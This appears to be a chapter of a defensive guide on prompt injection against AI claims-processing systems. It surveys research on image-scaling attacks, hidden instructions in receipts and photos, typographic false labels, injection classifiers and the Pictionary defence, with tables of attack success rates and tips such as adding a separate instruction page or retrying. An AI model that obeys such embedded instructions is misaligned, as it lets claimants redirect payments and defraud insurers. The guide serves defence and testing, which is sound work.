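Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated this attack on several products, including Google Assistant and Gemini's web interface. In Gemini's command-line tool, a harmless-looking picture made the tool send a user's calendar data to an outsider. That attack also depended on a setting that let the tool act without asking the user. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one. A claims reviewer who opens the original upload likewise doesn't see the version the model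 received.

Published attack success rates vary widely with the conditions. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports 84.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash when the attacker adjusts the picture after each reply, and 32.1% for fixed pictures. A claimant who quickly learns why each upload failed could adjust in a similar way, so there is reason to keep automatic replies brief and limit retries.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) shrank 512-pixel-wide pictures and counted an attack as successful if the model reported the hidden words only after shrinking. The attack succeeded 58.75% of the time at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. A receipt is unreadable at 64 pixels, so no working claims system would shrink one that far. But these results don't show that shrinking a large phone photograph to a readable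 size is safe. The researchers designed their pictures for the 64-pixel case, whereas Trail of Bits tailored its pictures to each product. In a separate test with web agents, one of the two models detected the hidden instruction 68% of the time, but both took a relevant harmful action in only about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% for ordinary pictures.

Blurring, compression and similar filters had almost no effect in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The attack succeeded 67% to 69% of the time with them and 68% without. Their own check, ScaleGuard, reads a picture at full size and in nine smaller versions, then rejects it if words missing from the full-size version repeatedly appear in the smaller ones. ScaleGuard cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% for a version of the attack retrained to evade it. It rejected none of 70 clean pictures, but with so few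 pictures, the actual false alarm rate could still be about 4%. It also has to read each picture ten times.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads and not shrinking them. That is hard for a company whose claimants use phone cameras. The company can instead shrink each picture once, in its own software, to a size that the model's vendor won't reduce further. It should then store that exact picture and show it to reviewers, who may notice any words that have appeared in it.

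### Pixel changes too small to notice

An attacker can also alter pixels without forming any words, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did in 2023. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) examined how often this delivers a chosen message and how often it only disturbs the answer. They used seven pictures and four small open models, and calculated the changes with access to the models' internals. They changed each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255 to try to deliver one of seven messages, such as a web address or a request for a card number. They then compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the original picture and one to the altered version.

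The answer changed noticeably in 66.4% of pairs. It contained anything related to the intended message in only 50 pairs (0.756%), and the message appeared word for word in just two. The 66.4% average hides large differences between models, since three models' answers changed almost every time and BLIP-2's never did. Without BLIP-2, the share of answers with any trace of the message rises to 1.1%. BLIP-2 may have been immune because it shrinks its pictures and compresses them heavily before the language model receives them, but the study did not test that explanation.

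The attack left traces of its message most often when the picture was a scanned bill, in 13 of 945 answers, compared with 8 for a photograph of a dog. The difference is too small to prove much. In one answer, the model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt and invented account details, which shows what such a failure could look like in claims work. The researchers also tried their best example once on GPT-4o, which mentioned distortion and read the original text correctly.

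Writing a sentence on the receipt is an easier way to get a claim approved than disturbing the model's reading of the image, and it is more likely to work. A disturbed reading can still produce a wrong total, as a smudge can. A person should look at the image if the model's answer describes things that are not on the page or differs sharply from the OCR transcript.

### Screening the words on the page

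A redrawn page can still contain visible printed instructions. To screen for them, the company needs a transcript of the page, even if the model that handles the claim reads only the page image.

The simplest screen is a list of rules that flags phrases such as a request to ignore earlier instructions. Rules run quickly and are easy to audit, but attackers can evade them by rewording the text, as David C warned. Rules also flag legitimate text, such as "pay within 7 days", a supplier's note to disregard an earlier invoice, or the "approved" printed on many card slips.

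A classifier trained on examples of attacks and harmless text gives each new text a score. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 of these classifiers on three sets of the kinds of records that software agents read. AgentDojo simulates agents doing tasks such as office work and banking, τ-bench simulates agents doing customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA consists of emails, tables and code. The table shows four of the classifiers and one general-purpose model that Liu used as a checker. For the detection columns, Liu adjusted each threshold to give 1% false alarms.

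| Screen | False alarms at the default setting, τ-bench | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as checker | 5.4% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard scored well on BIPIA but caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. Its training data included BIPIA documents, and Liu concludes that a classifier works on text whose form resembles its training examples. At its default setting, PIGuard also classified a bare message confirming a password change as an attack, with full confidence. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but two-thirds of the harmless shop and airline records. Receipts, with their short lines, codes and amounts, look more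 like those records than like emails. None of these tests used receipts, so a company has to measure false alarms on its own documents.

Other tests suggest that wording causes many false alarms. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a full set of defences flagged 5.7% of harmless passages, mostly because they contained instruction-like language. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), harmless text with security-related vocabulary was scored as almost certain to be an attack, and no threshold gave both good detection and few false alarms. An IT firm's invoice for "password reset" and "system override" could well trigger the same mistake.

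The third option is to ask a second model whether the text is trying to direct the software. It can take the context into account, but much depends on the question. Liu's checkers had to decide whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. A line that urges approval might pass that test, because the company did ask the software to decide whether to approve the claim. A better question for claims is whether the document comments on how anyone should handle or decide it, although this will flag more honest notes. The second model also reads the claimant's words and can be misled by them, so its reply should be limited to yes or no. (Researchers have built more specialised tools too, including DataSentinel, PromptLocate and DataFilter, to detect, locate or remove such text.)

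All three kinds of screen are unreliable when an instruction is worded as normal business. For example, a receipt might carry a note that the finance department has already cleared the expense and no further check is necessary. An honest employee might write the same note, and the screen doesn't have the finance department's records to verify it. The system can look up the approval in those records, but it should never accept the note itself as an approval.

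### Sixteen found, a thousand false alarms

Embedded instructions are probably rare in expense claims, so most of the documents that even a good screen flags will be harmless. Suppose a company receives 100,000 documents, of which 20 contain embedded instructions. A screen that detects 80% of them finds 16 and misses 4. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,980 harmless documents, so only about one in 64 flagged documents contains embedded instructions.

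At the earlier estimate of almost $7 a check, reviewing the flags costs nearly $6,800, or more than $420 for each instruction found. Many of the claims containing those instructions may be worth less than that. The CrackedPDFs hybrid, with its 4% false alarm rate, would produce about 4,000 wrong flags.

For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.016%, or about one in 6,250 harmless documents. To show that a screen is this accurate, a tester would have to run nearly 19,000 harmless documents through it without a false alarm, by the same rule that gave 3 in 500 for the audit of automatic payments.

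The company can make each flag cheaper to check by marking the suspicious line on the page image. If a reviewer then needs 20 seconds per flag, checking all 1,016 takes less than six hours and costs about $225. The company can hold a flagged claim back from automatic payment until the reviewer has checked it, without accusing the claimant of anything. Text that is both hidden and addressed to software deserves a full investigation, because an honest claimant has little reason to submit it.

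## Choosing between page images and transcribed text

Once the lunch receipt has passed the first checks, the company can give the model either the page image or an OCR transcript. Models tend to obey an embedded instruction less often when they read it in an image than when they read the same words in a transcript. They also make different mistakes with numbers in each format. The choice therefore affects both how easily a claimant can manipulate the software and how often it records a wrong total.

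### The same instruction as text and as a picture

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, one as text and one in a picture, such as requests for a sentence about a cat and a sentence about a dog. Across 420 queries per model, every model favoured the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it about twice as often as the picture, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. When given only one instruction, the models nearly always followed it in either form, so they could read the pictures.

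Models probably follow instructions in text more readily than instructions in pictures because developers teach them to follow instructions mainly with written examples, while pictures appear in training mostly as things to describe. Zhang and colleagues compared four open models before and after this stage of training, called instruction tuning. It raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-9B from 2.4% to 69.0% for text, but only from 0% to 4.8% for pictures. However, one of the four models already had a large gap between text and pictures before instruction tuning, so this stage may not fully explain the difference.

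In a more direct test, they trained three open models on 12,379 harmless instructions written in pictures. Attacks in pictures then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They didn't train a comparison group on the same instructions as text, so some of the increase may come from extra practice at following instructions of any kind. Even so, a company shouldn't treat the gap as permanent. Training a model to operate a computer from screenshots could also narrow it, so the next version of a model may follow instructions in pictures more readily than the current one.

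### Turning text into pictures as a defence

Zhang and colleagues used this gap to build a defence called Pictionary, which turns all untrusted text into a picture of plain black type on white before the model receives it. The company's own instructions stay as text. The researchers tested Pictionary on ten models with two benchmarks.

They built the first, DirectInject, themselves. A user supplies an article, a CV, an email or a piece of code, and asks for a summary and the answers to three questions. The middle of the document contains an instruction to take one of 14 unrelated actions, such as transferring money. The attack succeeds if the model calls the tool for that action, even with the wrong details.

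The second is AgentDojo, the simulation from the classifier tests, which covers office work, banking, travel bookings and workplace chat. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, each of which combines an ordinary task with an attacker's goal. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, the attacker's text appears where an outsider's words naturally would, such as in the body of an email. Code, rather than a second model, then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved. The banking tasks are the closest to claims work, but the original benchmark had no pictures.

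The table gives attack success rates for six of the ten models under seven fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, a test counts as a success for the attacker if any of the seven attacks works.

| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, picture | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
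| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 46.4% | 90.0% | 49.2% |

Presenting text as images did not raise the attack success rate for any of the ten models, but some remained easy to attack. On customer-service tasks without attacks, three models' completion rates fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points when every tool result arrived as an image. On software repairs, where one wrong character can spoil an edit, the rates of two of the three fell by 9 or 10 points. Images also raised the cost of each task by roughly 25% to 55%.

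### Attackers who adapt

Testing with fixed attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can change the wording after a failure. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried three adaptive methods. They trained a small model to write short additions to an attack, had an AI agent write whole attacks and refine them after seeing the victim's replies, and paid seven specialists about $20,000 for 144 hours of work. They then ran the pooled attacks from all three methods against AgentDojo's banking tasks. There were at most 45 combinations of task and attacker's goal, and a combination counted as broken if any one of the attacks worked.

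| Model | Broken, text | Broken, picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Page images helped Claude Haiku 4.5 a great deal but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite hardly at all, although they had nearly halved Gemini's rate under the fixed attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 improved by one combination each. The specialists could see every reply and tool call, whereas a claimant usually learns only whether the claim went through, so an ordinary claimant would probably do worse unless someone else had already found an attack and shared it.

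Zhang and colleagues also compared Pictionary with three defences that work on the text. DataFilter rewrites a document to remove instructions, PromptLocate deletes the suspicious passage, and DataSentinel blocks the whole document. The figures below cover three victim models on DirectInject, under three attacks that the AI agent wrote.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks still done correctly |
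|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% to 87.5% | 96% to 99% |
| PromptLocate | 71.4% to 85.7% | 94% to 99% |
| DataSentinel | 58.9% to 69.6% | Not measured |
| DataFilter | 12.5% to 32.1% | 87% to 88% |
| Pictionary | 3.6% | 99% to 100% |

Nobody tuned these attacks to beat a particular defence, so the ranking could change under harder testing. With adaptive attacks on the same benchmark, Pictionary's rate for GPT-5.4 mini in pictures was 17.8%, about five times the 3.6% in this comparison.

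### Which instructions keep their force in a picture

An average over many attacks can hide one kind that works nearly every time. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, separated three kinds. They took 191 English documents, each with a question about its contents, and inserted an instruction to do one of the following:

- **Append:** answer the question, then add a marker on a new line.
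- **Format:** put the marker and the answer on one line in a set layout.
- **Replace:** give a fixed phrase instead of the answer.

In claims work, an appended line might become a remark in the file, and a changed format might cause errors in the program that reads the model's reply. Replacement is the most dangerous of the three because the attacker's words take the place of the total or the recommendation.

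Six models received each document both as text and as page images. In both cases, the system prompt told them to treat the document as untrusted. The table shows how often they carried out the embedded instruction.

| Model | Append, text | Append, image | Format, text | Format, image | Replace, text | Replace, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% | 5.01% | 71.72% | 11.35% | 98.73% | 77.96% |
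| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% | 0.00% | 72.12% | 0.00% | 29.53% | 1.12% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% | 0.00% | 5.11% | 0.00% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% | 47.27% | 97.85% | 59.79% | 30.57% | 0.24% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10% | 4.48% | 61.63% | 1.92% | 0.24% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87% | 0.61% | 89.26% | 6.69% | 3.60% | 0.00% |

Every model obeyed fewer instructions of every kind when it read page images instead of transcribed text, but Qwen3-VL-8B still obeyed 77.96% of the replacement instructions in images. It obeyed only 5% of the instructions to append a marker, so a test that used only those would have made it look fairly safe. Gemini obeyed about half of the append and format instructions in images but almost none of the replacement instructions. Haiku 5.5 rarely obeyed any of the instructions in either form, so for these attacks the choice of model mattered more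 than the choice of input.

Of the six models, the researchers ran only Qwen3-VL-8B on their own machines. An insurer that doesn't want to send claim files to a vendor might also choose a small open model it can run itself, and should test replacement first.

### Reading an instruction without obeying it

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models ignored the instructions in pictures because they couldn't read them. They gave three models the same 90 documents and, in separate requests, asked them to copy out the inserted passage word for word, identify the instruction in it, and answer the ordinary question.

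When images contained append instructions, Gemini copied 91% of them correctly and identified 91%, but obeyed only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied 52%, identified 64% and obeyed none. Some attacks therefore failed even though the model could read the instructions. A failure to copy isn't good evidence of poor reading, because the model may have obeyed the instructions instead of copying them. Qwen did this in 89 of 90 cases when it was asked to copy replacement instructions supplied as text. An auditor who asks a model whether it noticed a suspicious line learns little about whether the model will obey it.

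Whether a model obeys instructions in a document also depends on what the user allows. The researchers kept the page the same and changed only the user's message, which either forbade or permitted the operation in the document without saying what it was. With permission, Gemini carried out every append and format instruction, whether it appeared as text or in an image. Qwen also obeyed instructions in images much more often when permitted. GPT-5-nano, with permission, obeyed nearly all the text instructions but far fewer of those in images.

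A company could give this permission by accident, with a prompt such as "follow the payment instructions on the invoice". Asking the model to record the payee, account number and due date gets the same information without telling it to follow instructions on the page.

Liu and colleagues also examined where Qwen holds an instruction. When they stopped the rest of the model from using the positions that contained the instruction, the success rate of append attacks fell from 91% to zero for text, but only from 53% to 47% for images. They had to block the whole page to stop the attacks in images. The part of the model that processes pictures had apparently spread the instruction across the page before the language part received it. A company that wants to hide a suspicious line from the model should therefore cover the line in the picture before the model processes it.

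### Larger type, extra pages and repeated attempts

Clearer page images make the attacks more effective. Enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels made Qwen follow replacement instructions over 25 percentage points more often, as did widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels. The coarsest images were safer, but they reduced Qwen's F1 score for answers on documents without attacks from 48.72 out of 100 at the default setting to 42.21.

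Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) found a similar effect in *Reading Between the Pixels*, where they put 1,000 harmful requests into pictures and added a message telling the model to follow the picture. At a type size of 6 pixels, four models complied with 0.3% to 24% of the requests. Compliance rose steeply up to about 10 pixels and then levelled off. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the requests as text and at most 8% as pictures, whereas Qwen3-VL-4B complied with nearly half in both forms. These tests measured whether models would help with something harmful, not whether they would obey a line on a receipt. But they suggest that shrinking pictures is a poor defence for claims work, because type too small for a model to read an instruction is also too small for it to read a tax line.

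The position of the instruction also made a large difference. Qwen obeyed none of the append instructions placed within the text in images of the 90 documents, but it produced exactly the requested result in 51% to 59% of cases when the instruction had its own page and wording that referred to the question. A claimant can add a page to an invoice as easily as a line. If the company sends each page to the model in a separate request, an instruction on a cover page can't affect how the model reads the total on the next page, though it can still affect what the model reports about the cover page.

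Placing two copies of a format instruction close together in an image also made Qwen 24 percentage points more likely to follow it. Repeating the append instruction hardly changed the result.

Page images can lose their advantage over text if the attacker gets several tries. Liu and colleagues prepared 16 versions of each instruction, ranked them on 30 documents and tried them in that order on 60 others. With one try, the success rate of append attacks on Qwen was 37 percentage points lower in images than in text. With eight tries, the difference was 3 points, and format attacks succeeded on every document in both forms. The pattern was the same for Gemini with both types of attack, but GPT-5-nano remained harder to attack through images. An employee who can resubmit a rejected receipt eight times has much the same opportunity as this attacker, which is another reason to limit retries.

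### How OCR can restore an instruction's force

Zhang and colleagues state that their defence gives no protection when the untrusted content is already an image, such as a photographed receipt. If the claimant has put an instruction in the photograph, the company gains nothing by redrawing the page. It must rely on its model's resistance to instructions in images.

Models are most likely to follow instructions when they receive them as text. This suggests that running OCR on a scan and passing on the transcript, the reverse of what Pictionary does, can make a model more likely to follow an instruction in the claimant's document than if it had seen the image.

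One experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this directly. They took pages with append and format instructions and gave Qwen the original text, the page image or an OCR transcript of that image. On 89 documents, it carried out the instruction in these shares of tests:

| What Qwen received | Obeyed |
|---|---|
| Original text | 70.96% |
| OCR transcript of the page image | 41.80% |
| Page image | 1.11% |

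OCR mistakes did little to protect Qwen from the instruction. Correcting the instruction's transcript raised the rate at which Qwen obeyed it by only 3.33 percentage points, which could be chance. The correction raised the share of exact results by 14.44 points, so the mistakes mostly made Qwen misspell the marker.

This is still thin support for a general rule. The experiment covered one small model, two kinds of instruction and cleanly printed pages rather than crumpled receipts. Qwen already obeys replacement instructions in images so often that OCR has less room to increase its compliance. A transcript may add little risk for a model like Haiku 5.5, which ignored nearly all of these instructions as text.

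The same reasoning applies wherever a pipeline turns an image into text, including free-text fields such as the merchant's name. In the car-damage pipeline of Hogale and colleagues, any instruction that reached the text-only coverage step would have arrived as text, its stronger form. Sending the page image and the transcript together probably has the same drawback, because the instruction is still present as text. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured obedience with both inputs.

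Some of what a claimant submits starts as text, such as a note typed into the expense app, an email or a description of an accident. Pictionary suits these well. A company could convert the employee's note to an image for the model and keep the original text for its records.

### Reading amounts and account numbers exactly

Most documents contain no embedded instruction, so the choice of input for them depends mainly on which gives the right figures. Page images currently give better accuracy overall than transcribed text. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions about company support articles and longer reports. With only the relevant pages supplied, average accuracy on the articles was 61% from OCR text, 71% from page images and 73% from both. On the reports it was 56%, 66% and 66%. Images cost about 1.5 times as much as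 text, and using both cost about twice as much. Many of the questions were about screenshots and diagrams, which gave images an advantage they wouldn't have on a plain receipt.

Results on business documents are more mixed. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on three sets of invoices and found that they generally did better with the image than with structured text converted from it. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that are now old on supply-chain and finance documents, and found large differences between them. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 76.8 out of 100 from images and 74.1 from OCR text, while Claude 3 Opus scored 50.1 from images and 70.1 from OCR text. Across models, using images led to more misread characters but fewer values assigned to the wrong field.

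The better choice also depends on document length. In Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues' *DISCO* (2026), answers taken directly from images of single-page forms and letters contained the right information 90.8% of the time, compared with 87.6% through OCR. On documents of several pages, OCR did better, at 56.2% compared with 49.8%. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) reports a larger gain from a pipeline that included OCR, used in banks' identity checks on customers. The pipeline cleaned the scans, ran OCR and selected the relevant pages before a vision-language model extracted the fields. It improved accuracy by 20.7% to 31.9% over sending the PDF directly, but the gain can't be attributed to OCR alone because several steps changed at once.

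Averages like these reveal little about how accurately software reads the digits that decide a payment. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) criticizes the usual measure, the share of characters read wrongly, for treating all characters alike. If the lunch receipt has 400 characters and the software reads 45.36 as 95.36, the error rate is only 0.25%, the same as for one wrong letter in "thank you", but the employee receives more than twice the right amount.

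Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately ten models transcribed pictures of AgentDojo pages. Every model got at least 97.2% of words right, but for words containing a digit, an @ sign or part of a web address, the rate ranged from 92.5% to 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5, whose security improved so much with pictures, copied 92.7% of these words correctly from pictures and 100% from text. Many of the errors were in long account numbers, where models dropped a zero, added one or repeated a group of digits. A model that reads a four-digit total correctly may therefore still send money to the wrong account.

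Some vision-language models also correct the text they transcribe. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) asked 15 systems to transcribe printed pages containing deliberately misspelt words. When the letters inside a word were scrambled, the two traditional OCR programs never restored the normal spelling. Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% of the scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a vision-language model built for OCR, restored 59%. Gemini 3 Flash restored none. Errors also became more common in nearby words that had not been altered. The test changed letters, not amounts, but a model could alter an unusual merchant name or product code in the same way. Replacing a traditional OCR program with a vision-language model that only transcribes therefore sacrifices some exactness, and any instruction embedded in the document still reaches the agent as text.

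Models sometimes invent figures when reading receipts. For *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 10,656 receipts, tickets and hotel bills and kept 2,000 for testing. Both models they examined closely made more errors on the invoice number than on any other field. A specially trained Qwen model confused digits such as 1 and 7, while Gemini 3 Pro often made up a plausible number when the receipt had none. Models also occasionally changed an item's price or added a tax line to make the items match the total, so a reading can be wrong even when its figures add up.

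Some models are also worse at combining facts from different places when they read page images instead of text. An example of this task is checking whether a hotel bill falls within the dates of an approved trip. Liu and colleagues wrote a question for each of their 191 documents that required two pieces of evidence. Qwen's F1 score was 59.22 with text and 36.71 with images, so its image score was 61.99% of its text score, compared with 98.71% on the original questions. On the combined questions, GPT-5-nano's image score was 89.35% of its text score, and the other four models scored between 97% and 103%.

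Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Reading, Not Thinking*. They found that models often skip step-by-step working when a problem arrives as an image. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 93.56% correctly from text and 30.71% from images. When it first transcribed each image and then worked from its own transcript, it answered 94.77% correctly. GPT-5.2 scored about 96% with both text and images. Transcribing first repairs the reasoning, but on a claimant's document it would also turn any embedded instruction into text. Ordinary code can compare two dates or add up a column without that risk.

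Security can be roughly weighed against accuracy using the earlier example of 100,000 documents with 20 embedded instructions among them. At Qwen's rates for append and format, the software would obey about eight instructions from transcripts and probably none from page images. If page images also caused one extra wrong total in every hundred documents, they would add 1,000 wrong totals. Misreadings would then far outnumber obeyed instructions, but many would be small or easy to detect, whereas an attacker picks the amount and can reuse a method that works.

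### Choosing for a particular model and task

The company doesn't have to give the transcript to the model to benefit from it. It can give the model the page image and send the OCR transcript to ordinary code, which compares the two readings of the total, date and payee. Code that only compares characters can't obey a sentence. The two readings also tend to fail on different items. Pottanigari and colleagues found that on 19% to 25% of questions, exactly one of the two inputs led to a right answer. This arrangement is a sensible starting point for short receipts and invoices, and the company can test whether its own model and documents justify something else:

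1. List the wrong outputs that would cost money, such as a changed total, an added remark or a recommendation to approve.
2. For each output, insert the same embedded instructions into test documents and supply them as page images, as OCR transcripts and as both together. Use the real prompt and the real picture size, and allow several attempts at each.
3. On genuine documents, count how often each input gives exactly the right total, date, payee and account number.
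4. Rule out any model that often produces a costly output under attack, whatever its average. If two inputs are about equally safe, take the one that reads the important fields better.
5. Repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model, or the company changes the prompt or the picture size.

The right input may differ between tasks within one company.

| Task | What the model should receive | How to use OCR |
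|---|---|---|
| Extract fields from a one-page receipt | The page image | Code compares the important fields |
| Read a bank account number | The page image | Code compares every digit, and any difference stops the payment |
| Find facts in a long scanned file | Page images or a transcript, whichever does better in the tests | If the model gets the transcript, it may only fill in fixed fields |
| Combine facts from several documents | Dates, amounts and codes already extracted from each page | Code checks each value before passing it on |
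| Read an employee's typed note | A picture of the note, if tests show that this model obeys pictures less | Not needed, because the original text is available |

The choice is hardest for long scanned files, because OCR may be clearly more accurate for them, and the company may have to accept a model that is easier for embedded instructions to manipulate. The company can limit the damage by restricting the model's output to dates, amounts and choices from a fixed list, so that no sentence written by the claimant reaches the next step. An embedded instruction could still make the model return a wrong amount in the correct format.

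## Reading damage photographs that contain words

Photographs submitted as evidence of damage often contain writing too, such as a number plate, a shop sign or the label on a crushed parcel. Suppose a policyholder tapes a garage's estimate of 2,400 for a new bumper beside a light scratch on the old one and photographs them together. A model asked how bad the damage is may report that the bumper needs replacing.

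The estimate contains no instructions to the software, so a screen for embedded instructions would let it through. It is a false label, which needs a different safeguard from an instruction.

| Writing in the photograph | What it is | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A note telling the software to approve the claim | Embedded instruction | The model obeys |
| An estimate for damage that isn't there | False content | The model reports the written damage, not the visible damage |
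| A number plate or odometer | Evidence | The software misreads it, or covers it up |
| A shop sign in the background | Irrelevant text | Usually nothing |

### False labels, from CLIP to newer models

The weakness first became known through CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined how CLIP represents words and objects. In an example reported by The Decoder, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod because of a handwritten note reading "iPod". OpenAI pointed out that such an attack takes only pen and paper. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) notes that many current vision-language models use CLIP to encode pictures, so the finding still matters.

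Newer models resist simple labels much better, though some do so better than others. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,162 photographs of objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated word on them, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". A second version of each photograph has the writing painted over in the colour of the note. The models had to choose between the object and the written word.

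| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |

Gemma 3 12B did little better than a coin toss when the writing was visible. LLaVA 1.6 did better with a larger language model behind the same image encoder, scoring 58% with 13 billion parameters and 85% with 34 billion.

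However, a single unrelated word is an easy test. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, found that GPT-4.1 mini answered correctly 99.1% of the time on the photographed sticky notes, but only 54.8% of the time when a model had written false text to suit each picture. They also found that text misled models mainly when it was relevant to the question. A repair estimate is therefore more dangerous than a shop sign, because it is about what the insurer wants to know.

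None of these tests included questions about damage. For buildings, *DamageArbiter* (2026), a paper on street photographs taken after disasters, describes the reliability of CLIP-based damage assessment as underexplored. The paper covers ordinary pictures, not misleading signs.

### A number written on the picture

Damage is a matter of degree, so a label can shift a model's rating of it without changing what the model takes the object to be. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) added a written rating to each of 700 street photographs and asked six small open models to rate the photographs' visual appeal from 0 to 10. When the written number was 2, 4, 6 or 8, Qwen3-VL-8B returned that number for every photograph. Its ratings moved by 2.4 points on average across all the numbers tested, compared with 0.6 for Gemma-4-E4B, the most resistant model.

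Shalankin also tested different wordings on three of the models. A bare score label generally had more effect than a request to give that score. A remark that another person had given that score had the least effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect.

Visual appeal is partly a matter of taste, and text may sway a model less when it judges a visible dent. Asking the model for the repair cost seems riskier, since a photograph of a bumper doesn't show what a new one costs. The insurer can avoid asking for it. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a vision model assesses the physical damage and the insurer's own cost and coverage calculations turn that assessment into a payment. The model then has no field in which to enter the 2,400 on the estimate, although that figure could still lead it to rate the damage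 "severe" instead of "minor".

### Orders in photographs, and Cisco's tests of image quality

Better language models seem to resist false labels, but they may also be better at following orders written in an image. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) added instructions to a photograph of a tiger. Every model tested could read the words, but none of the open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer obeyed them. LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4 obeyed a simple order to give a greeting, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4o obeyed one to describe a different animal. The test used only one picture, and the models are now old. Newer models can read well and still refuse, as Haiku 5.5 did with nearly all the instructions on document pages. An insurer should therefore test labels and orders separately, because a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

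Claim photographs are often blurred or taken at an angle, which might prevent a written order in them from working. Balakrishnan and colleagues at Cisco tested this with their 1,000 harmful requests, printed in black on a white square 1,024 pixels wide. They tried twelve type sizes from 6 to 28 pixels, and altered pictures with 20-pixel type in nine ways. The table gives the attack success rate for some of these conditions.

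| What the model received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, 6-pixel type | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Picture, 8-pixel type | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Picture, 12-pixel type | 7.0% | 18.8% | 75.5% | 42.7% |
| Picture, 28-pixel type | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| 20-pixel type, unaltered | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
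| 20-pixel type, low contrast | 7.6% | 14.9% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| 20-pixel type, moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
| 20-pixel type, turned 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| 20-pixel type, heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| The same requests as text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

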